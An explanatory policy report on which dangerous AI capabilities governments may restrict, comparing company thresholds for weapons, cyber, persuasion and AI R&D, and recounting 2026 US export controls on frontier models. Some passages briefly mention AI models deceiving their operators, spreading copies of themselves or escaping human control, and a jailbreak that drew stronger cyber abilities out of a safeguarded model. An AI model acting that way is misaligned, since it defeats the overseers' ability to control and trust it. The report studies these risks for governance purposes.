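# Which dangerous AI capabilities governments will want to restrict, and when they will arrive

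## What is being asked, and why would governments care?

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The same model usually has many harmless and profitable uses, so a government can rarely just get rid of it and has to decide who may have it.

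*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions on how the world should handle advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their questions are shaped by their view that the present course has an unacceptably high chance of ending in human extinction.

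Two of those questions are about what governments will want to restrict. In a passage on how AI spreads, Barnett and Scher ask, "What dangerous capabilities will the government want to ensure are not widely available?" Later, when discussing what might push the United States toward a nationalized AI project, they ask which dangerous capabilities the government will "care about solely controlling". Both times they also ask when the capabilities might arrive. By "the government" they mean the US government, though any government could ask the same questions.

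### Two kinds of restriction

The questions sound alike, but they come from different fears.

If a model could walk a novice through making a biological weapon, a government would have little use for it, since it can hire biologists. It would want to keep the model from terrorists and reckless people, but it would lose nothing if a vetted vaccine laboratory had access. This is restricted availability, in which approved users may have a capability but the public or a rival does not. Threats of punishment can't replace such restrictions because, as Barnett and Scher point out, it is hard to retaliate against a suicide terrorist.

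AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The first country to have it might pull so far ahead that no other country could effectively challenge it, which Barnett and Scher call a decisive strategic advantage. The fear is that another state will get the capability, which is worth most to whoever holds it alone. Every approved user is also one more person who might leak it. A government that thought this way would want sole control, reserving the capability for itself and those it directs.

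A rough test is whether the government would be content for a well-guarded private company to keep the capability and sell it to vetted customers. If so, restricting availability is enough.

The two questions overlap. Barnett and Scher count foreign rivals, alongside terrorists, among the people to whom AI might dangerously spread. Their example of something a government might want sole control over is a weapons threshold, OpenAI's "Critical" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They also refer the reader to the same two earlier works under both questions, which suggests that they knew of no list made specifically for either one. This is a gap, because a list of capabilities that could cause a catastrophe doesn't settle who should be allowed to have them.

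### Models, weights and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a huge set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet can also switch that access off. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

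A developer can't switch off an open-weight model, because it publishes the weights for anyone to download and can't reach the copies, even if it later takes down the page. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Holden Karnofsky warned in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that anyone with the weights could undo that training. So a government that wants to keep an open-weight model's abilities from the public has to act before publication. Afterwards it can still punish people for using the model, or try to defend against them.

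How much a model matters depends on its uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's or group's chance of doing something compared with the tools they would otherwise have, such as textbooks and search engines. Karnofsky's primer describes the ideal experiment. Researchers would take reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them all the same money, time and basic equipment, let only some of them use the model, and see whether those people more often succeeded in producing and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run this experiment because it would be too dangerous. Testers can use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute instead, but these are slow and expensive, so they more often ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably can't give much help with a weapon, but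 a good result doesn't show that a model can.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must act. Karnofsky (2024) uses the term "tripwire capability" for a threshold that would call for strong and costly safeguards, and proposes six in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Thresholds are written down in advance so that people who disagree about when or whether a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

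### Why forecast capabilities to forecast governments?

Barnett and Scher don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI will become strategically important, both militarily and economically.
2. Private development with little state involvement will then be untenable.
3. The arrival of the capability a government most wants to control will trigger its intervention.
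4. So a forecast of when that capability arrives helps to forecast the intervention.

The claim about strategic importance is the easiest to accept. Barnett and Scher assume that the US government will eventually take the security and economic effects of advanced AI seriously. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity is decent evidence that this has begun. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) interprets the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Because Barnett and Scher say only "eventually", their assumption is not much help in estimating a date.

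Barnett and Scher call the current situation "untenable", which could mean either that it is unsafe or that it won't last. In this situation, which they call Light-Touch, companies run AI development and the government mostly leaves them to it. They give three reasons. AI could upset the balance of power between states, people will misuse it, and developers don't know how to make advanced systems reliably pursue the goals they intend. These are good reasons to think that Light-Touch is unsafe, but they don't show that it will end, because unsafe arrangements can last a long time. To support that prediction, they rely on how hard it is to imagine governments staying out once AI affects national security, and that seems like fairly weak support.

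The record since then is mixed. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda still described the world as Light-Touch as of April 2026. In November, the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put the budget of the federal centre that tests AI models at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader. But Trump's new Super Intelligence Force began work in October by telling AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That is more government involvement than before, but far less than a takeover.

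Under Light-Touch, as Barnett and Scher describe it, the government may still impose security rules and buy AI for military use, much as it deals with defence contractors. In a national project, government officials are in charge instead of chief executives and boards. Government involvement can therefore grow a great deal without proving Barnett and Scher right. The arguments mostly support the prediction that officials will get involved, which is much weaker than the prediction that they will take over.

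Some people oppose government control of AI. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, always on the same grounds. He is mainly arguing about what governments should do, but if he is right about the pattern, today's calls for control are weak evidence that governments will impose it.

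The idea that one capability will trigger intervention is probably the weakest part of the question, because a government may only want access. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly creates no mandatory licence. Early access might be all a government needs for cyber defence, since it can find and fix its own weaknesses first. It does much less to stop a novice from using AI to make a biological weapon, because that danger comes from other people's access. It also wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted AI R&D automation precisely because its rivals lacked it. The premise therefore seems more plausible for biological weapons and AI R&D than for cyber defence.

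Governments also intervene in AI for reasons unrelated to danger. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported that Trump was exploring a government stake in AI companies so that the American public would share the profits. We can't use a forecast about weapons to predict when a government would take a stake for that reason.

A government may also act late, or in response to an incident rather than a threshold. The June directive against Anthropic came after the company had released the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig relays Anthropic's account that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards on one model's cybersecurity abilities. On that account, even a correct forecast of the model's abilities would not have predicted when the directive came or how short the episode would be. Anthropic restored access about three weeks later, according to *Fable’s Return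 and Fallout*. The government also hesitated over the executive order. Trump signed it after a postponement, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access instead of 30.

The date of an intervention is the date of the capability plus however long the government takes to notice, agree and act. Forecasts of AI progress estimate only the first of these, and they do it badly. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) argues that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limits it once had, so risks that haven't appeared yet could appear quickly. The delay wouldn't matter much if it were always a few months, but it could be years, or it could depend on a scandal. Governments can also act before the capability arrives. American export controls on advanced chips, which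 require sellers to get permission before transferring the technology to foreign persons or countries, restrict an ingredient of future AI systems before anyone has built them. A capability forecast can reasonably raise or lower the estimated odds of intervention in a given period, but predicting a date also requires a theory of how governments behave.

### What the answer is for

Governments could use these forecasts to time nonproliferation measures, the steps that stop dangerous AI from spreading, which take time to put in place. Barnett and Scher have in mind export controls, better security for model weights, and protection for the techniques that make models more capable. They think that on the current path, companies will build advanced systems before they can secure them against theft by states. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer similarly argues that a developer that expects to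 reach a tripwire in a certain number of years knows when its safeguards must be ready.

For this purpose the most useful forecast is probably the earliest plausible date, not the most likely one. A government that restricts a model too early denies people its benefits for a while but can lift the restriction later, whereas a government that waits until someone has published the weights can't undo the release.

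The question about sole control instead helps predict how and when the present arrangement might end. One possibility is what Barnett and Scher call a US National Project, in which the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development, tries to keep other countries from advancing, and races to build systems far smarter than human experts. They consider this reckless and prefer an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide, followed by an international halt. If they knew roughly when a government would feel pressure to seize a capability, they would know how long there was to build the Off Switch.

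Which capability arrives first may also affect whether governments cooperate or race, so the order of arrival could matter as well as the dates. No major power gains when terrorists can make biological weapons, so that danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate, whereas AI R&D automation gives them a reason to race. This is speculative, and a frightened government could cooperate and race at the same time.

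Barnett and Scher follow the question about wide availability with another that bears on both uses: how far could AI spread before an Off Switch stopped being feasible? They worry about the spread even of models with no direct use as weapons, if those models can help with AI research. Each new holder could carry on developing frontier AI, so anyone seeking a halt would have one more party to persuade or stop.

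## Which capabilities are on the published lists, and where do they draw the line?

Most published lists of dangerous capabilities come from AI companies, which wrote them to decide when their own models need stronger safeguards. The lists also help predict what governments will want to restrict, because legislators have borrowed from them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

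Nearly all the lists include biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI R&D. They differ much more on how capable a model has to be and whom it has to help. A forecast depends on those details, because a model that can help a science graduate make a known weapon might arrive years before one that can help an expert design a new one.

### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Karnofsky wrote his 2024 sketch partly because companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He starts from five criteria for a good tripwire:

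1. There is a plausible way for a widely deployed model with the capability, and without special safeguards, to add to the risks society already faces.
2. Getting the risk down to a low level could take difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix works, a developer should just apply it.
3. Without those safeguards there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
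4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of a very demanding test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage figures rule out many capabilities. Karnofsky argues that if AI made fraud much easier, early incidents might push banks to improve detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses got very large. A pandemic is different, since COVID-19 cost trillions. To keep the list from becoming too speculative, he mostly sticks to abilities that some people already have, and he imagines the AI as a remote worker who can write code and use the internet but can't go anywhere in person.

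This leaves him with six candidates:

- AI that advises someone with a college education, some time and money, and no deep expertise as well as a human expert would, so that this person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.
- AI that lifts several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to at least the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023.
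- AI that brings a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations up to the standard of the best intelligence services.
- AI that dramatically speeds up the discovery of new, high-value software vulnerabilities or ways to exploit them.
- AI that dramatically increases how many people professional persuaders can sway per dollar.
- AI that does all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar cost, or that by any route makes AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024.

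The word "dramatically" is vague. Karnofsky treats specific numbers as examples, which a company or government could adjust according to how much risk it will accept.

Only the tripwire for basic weapons is about novices, while those for state weapons programmes and cyber operations are about second-tier states catching up. The United States already has top-tier intelligence services, so it would gain little and lose an advantage if AI gave a mid-sized state the same abilities. AI R&D is the capability on the list that a government would most obviously want for itself. Karnofsky estimates that the top research teams have a few hundred people each at most, and that AI able to replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. A state that started far behind could catch up by stealing the model's weights.

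Karnofsky didn't design his criteria to identify the capabilities a government would want sole control over. A capability that gave one country a military edge without causing a catastrophe could fail his damage test and still be the one a government most wanted to keep to itself.

He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That seems a weak reason to reject his list, since his tripwires would require those companies to adopt costly safeguards. A bigger weakness, which he admits, is that nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the threat behind any of the six items on his list. He relied on conversations with company staff, government AI safety institutes and subject experts, plus rough estimates of the damage.

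*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Toby Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier list of nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). Several of these are things an AI might do against the people running it, whereas most of Karnofsky's entries concern how people might use an AI. A government seems unlikely to want sole control of a model's ability to deceive its own operators.

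### How would anyone know that a model had crossed the line?

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest test of the capability that somebody could in principle run within about a year. In his novice example, the model must coach a beginner from start to finish through a harmless task about as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon. For cyber operations, people like the staff of a mid-level state programme would use the model to attempt top-tier attacks on partners who had agreed to be targets. For persuasion, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to an ordinary campaign or an AI-run one and compare the cost per changed vote.

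These tests may be most useful as a guide for designing ones that are easier to run. If a model needs a certain skill to pass the limit evaluation, a developer can test for that skill alone and stop there if the model lacks it. Passing the limit evaluation doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. But there is then no practical way left to show that the capability is absent, so Karnofsky thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it is present, and act on that assumption.

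It seems likely that developers will often act when they can no longer rule a capability out, which may be well before the capability exists. Forecasters should therefore predict when developers will reach that point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that they had. When officials read that a model has "reached" a level, the company may only have been unable to rule it out.

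### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. High capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with these capabilities. Critical capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. They require safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate ones.

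OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests a lower financial threshold, of billions of dollars, or thousands of deaths. OpenAI's governance framework, written to comply with Californian and European law, counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one OpenAI chose for itself. A government that uses the legal thresholds could want to restrict capabilities that the companies' own lists leave out.

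The table compares selected thresholds. Anthropic's come from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thresholds for manipulation and AI R&D. For DeepMind's biology threshold, the table uses the 2024 wording that Karnofsky quotes, but the company has since sharpened its definitions.

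| Area | List | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Karnofsky, basic | A non-expert has a substantial chance of making and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon |
| Biology and chemistry | Karnofsky, advanced | Several mid-level state programmes match top experts of 2023 |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background get meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
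| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds get significant help in obtaining and deploying potentially catastrophic weapons |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon |
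| Biology | Google DeepMind, 2024 | A non-expert gets significant help in developing known biological threats |
| Cyber | Karnofsky, general | A mid-level state's remote operations match the best intelligence services |
| Cyber | Karnofsky, narrow | Discovery of high-value vulnerabilities or exploits speeds up dramatically |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
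| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | Without human intervention, the model develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems; or it plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| Persuasion | Karnofsky | Professional persuasion becomes dramatically more cost-effective |
| Persuasion | Flynn and colleagues | People could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm |
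| AI R&D | Karnofsky | AI does the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or progress accelerates dramatically |
| AI R&D | OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| AI R&D | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
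| AI R&D | Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part through automation |
| AI R&D | Flynn and colleagues | AI accelerates AI research to potentially destabilizing levels |

The lower thresholds for weapons all describe roughly the same person, somebody with a little training and no real expertise, but they differ on what this person must be able to do. OpenAI's High level requires only that people could create a known threat. Karnofsky and Anthropic also require that they could release or deploy it and that the result could be catastrophic, so OpenAI's threshold is probably easier to reach.

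OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so the help counts even if a rival's model already offers the same thing. That baseline makes sense for judging how much AI has changed the danger overall. But a government achieves little by restricting one model if people can download an equally helpful open-weight model, whichever threshold the restricted model has crossed.

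Two forecasters could both predict "AI R&D automation" and mean events that are years apart, because Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line in different places. Anthropic's line would be crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double progress, so giving every engineer an excellent assistant could still fall far short of that line. OpenAI's Critical level requires something closer to five times the speed of 2024.

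Anthropic's R&D threshold also comes closest to the question about sole control. It covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Of these fields, the company currently tests only AI R&D.

Anthropic's policy apparently has no threshold for cyber attacks. Yet the company says that worry about one model's cyber abilities led the US government to act against it in June. If so, a forecaster watching only Anthropic's formal thresholds would not have been tracking the capability that prompted the government to act.

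### How OpenAI moved its Critical level

Barnett and Scher's example for sole control is OpenAI's Critical level for CBRN weapons. They cited the first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI had replaced that version in April 2025, a month before their agenda appeared.

Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical if it met any one of three conditions:

1. Expert: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control, whose members are deadly and spread easily.
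2. Anyone: it gives enough help for "anyone" to be able to create a known CBRN threat.
3. Automation: connected to tools and equipment, it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new CBRN threat without human intervention.

The expert condition remains almost word for word in 2025, in a category that now covers only biology and chemistry. The automation condition covers only biological threats. The "anyone" condition is gone, and the closest remaining equivalent is the High level, which concerns people with a basic technical background.

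A model that could coach a person with no training through making a known biological weapon would have been rated Critical under OpenAI's 2023 rules, but would only be rated High today. Under the old rules, OpenAI couldn't develop a model further if it still scored Critical after mitigations, whereas now it can release a model with this ability once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

In a forecast, the 2023 event happens on the earliest of three dates, min(E, N, A), because any one condition was enough. E is the date for the expert condition, N for "anyone" and A for automation. The 2025 event happens on min(E′, A′), where E′ and A′ are the dates for the narrower versions of the expert and automation conditions. Narrowing a condition or removing an alternative can't make the event happen sooner, so the 2025 event can't come before the 2023 one. It comes later if the "anyone" condition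 would have been met first.

Copying a known weapon takes no invention, which suggests that AI could help people do it sooner than it could help them make new ones. But if OpenAI meant "anyone" literally, that is a very demanding standard, and an expert with a good model might make a new weapon before a complete beginner could copy a known one.

The edit also changed the kind of threat Critical describes. The deleted "anyone" condition concerned public access, the worry behind restricted availability. The remaining text concerns experts and automated laboratories, which is closer to what a state programme would have. High now covers most of the worry about novices. The 2025 text is therefore a somewhat better example of what Barnett and Scher had in mind than the version they cited.

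In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI lowered the threshold. The 2023 text required a Critical model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 text requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Any model that meets the old condition also meets the new one, so the change can only bring forward the date when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 post that put the company's Astra model at this level, describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Astra might therefore not have met the old condition, although it could still have qualified under the alternative about planning and executing new attacks, which OpenAI did not change.

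OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed these definitions since. The top tiers in its governance framework repeat the 2025 wording for both cyber and biology. OpenAI may replace them, though. In August, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, by late September it was writing rules for "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence about the risks of a training run.

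InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared industry limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might be easy to forecast, but the forecast wouldn't show whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

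Anthropic also revises its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for AI R&D and novel weapons. Because thresholds change, forecasts about them should name the version or, better, quote the definition.

OpenAI's 2025 edit removed an early warning too. In 2023 a model also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop even a weak new threat, which OpenAI saw as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Google DeepMind did the opposite in April 2026, adding "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch less extreme risks sooner. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for something similar between Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. It notes that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons even though it judged that its model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. Governments may likewise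 act before a model reaches a threshold.

### Persuasion, vulnerabilities and nuclear weapons

The lists disagree most openly about persuasion. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked it, and defined the Critical level as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and left it to other measures, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold.

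OpenAI's reason was that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. The company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to elections probably struggles to meet the last criterion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the argument. He accepts that much of the response to persuasive AI has to come from society but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He has a point about the old Critical level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would surely be a severe danger. The case for tracking the modest improvements that would come first is weaker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI can produce propaganda at scale but that political influence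 still requires an audience and a place on the platforms.

Even if AI persuasion is dangerous, restricting it may be the wrong response. Karnofsky suggests that letting everyone use AI for persuasion could sometimes be better, because a ban would favour whoever was willing to break it. Officials would also have a conflict of interest, since by deciding who could use the most persuasive AI, they would be deciding who could best persuade voters. Persuasion therefore seems a poor candidate for open restriction in a democracy, though a government might quietly want the capability for itself.

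Vulnerability discovery is a difficult case because defenders want it as well as attackers. Karnofsky doubts that it poses a major risk by itself, since software makers could use it to find and patch their own flaws, and an attacker needs much more than one working exploit. It becomes dangerous if new attacks arrive faster than anyone can patch, or if a state uses a stolen model in private. He thinks that if attacks like NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion in 2017, became common, the damage could reach tens of billions a year. But he considers the case for this tripwire weaker than for some of his others.

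AI already helps defenders a great deal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that this is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. An attacker with an equally good model could have found many of these issues first. So a government has good reason to want defenders to get such a model before the public does, but little reason to keep it from everyone.

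Nuclear weapons are not on Karnofsky's list of six capabilities, and in 2025 OpenAI moved them to a list of subjects that need more research. According to OpenAI's governance framework, it did so because much of the knowledge needed for a working weapon is classified, and a builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment. Governments restricted all of this long before AI, so a model that can explain some physics makes less difference here than it might in biology.

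Secrecy also makes the threshold hard to test. Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A company could run a similar test with an AI model, but it would need people with security clearances to judge whether the design would work. OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. If a model crossed the nuclear threshold, officials would probably know first, and outsiders might find out only when the government acted.

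## What have governments actually tried to restrict?

A government's restrictions are probably better evidence of what it wants than its officials' speeches. But officials have to work with the legal powers they already have. Export laws mostly reach foreigners, so officials who use them will look worried about foreigners even if their main fear is domestic criminals.

### From named harms to a count of operations

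President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was aimed at models that could escape human control through deception, find and exploit software flaws automatically in powerful cyber operations, or make it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody had good tests for these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Developers had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which suggests that biology worried officials most.

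That order required reports but did not restrict anything. In January 2025, Biden's officials went further and required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except open-weight models. Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, and his administration rescinded the weights rule in May 2025. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, reports that California's SB 53 and a new Chinese proposal use the same threshold.

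A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes the count convenient for regulators. But the count is poor evidence of which capability they feared, since the weights rule would have covered a model that excelled at poetry even if it was useless at hacking. The rule does show that some officials wanted to keep the best American models away from rivals, whatever those models' particular strengths.

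### An order about cyber attacks

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, went back to capabilities but named only cyber abilities. According to the order's text on the White House website, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of these abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention biological weapons or AI R&D.

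*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was adept at finding software flaws. The order looks like a response to that warning. A biological scare might have produced a different order, so this one doesn't show that the administration is indifferent to biology.

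Much of the order aims to spread the capability. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service, a memorandum Trump signed three days later directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. Both documents are consistent with the government wanting defenders to have the capability before attackers do.

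The commitment in Trump's order not to create a mandatory licence applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law.

### Eighteen days offline

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

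Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Reuters saw his letter, and iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* relays its account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of this concern.

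Anthropic believed the real cause was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government it could get Mythos-level abilities out of Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

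The two explanations are compatible, because a jailbreak that works for Amazon would presumably work for a Chinese intelligence agency. But the licence requirement doesn't fit either explanation very well, since on paper it left American criminals free to use Fable while shutting out Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign staff. One customer with employees in Canada sued. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks the public record gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

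In *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), members of Congress asked what the factual basis for the finding was and whether the department had followed the required process with other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). That answers the legal question but does not reveal which of the models' capabilities led to the finding.

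The order in which the government restored access to the models suggests that officials cared a great deal about who the users were. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable, which Anthropic had built for the public, stayed restricted until Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and customers began regaining access on 1 July. If officials had cared only about how capable a model was, they would have released Fable first.

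### Who chose the customers?

On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The government had asked for this restriction. According to CNN, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had taken over decisions about access to frontier models that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. One source said a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, would let the White House decide which companies got new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

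The claims about future releases rest on unnamed sources, but OpenAI's own announcement supports the one about GPT-5.6. Lutnick also weakened the denial by posting that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The official may be right in the narrow sense that no law made OpenAI ask permission. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, and a request made in those circumstances is hard to refuse. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. That seems about right for June, but it's less clear whether it still fits, because nobody has published the rules that replaced those improvised decisions.

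### The unpublished framework

Those rules are the voluntary framework that Trump's order asked for. Officials finished it in August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Companies would store a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day government review, keep detailed access logs and limit which of their employees could use it.

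The public therefore doesn't know what capability threshold triggers American action, which is the critics' main complaint. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know which models count, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official replied that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The threshold itself is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments.

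The government can reasonably keep a cyber test secret, because a published one could show rivals what American agencies know how to do, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Those reasons don't explain why it should also hide the review procedure or the rules for choosing partners. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat two equally capable models alike.

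Other public evidence has become scarcer too. In August, Congress began asking why the federal AI testing centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain systems, according to AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on oversight, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that it creates no enforceable federal requirements.

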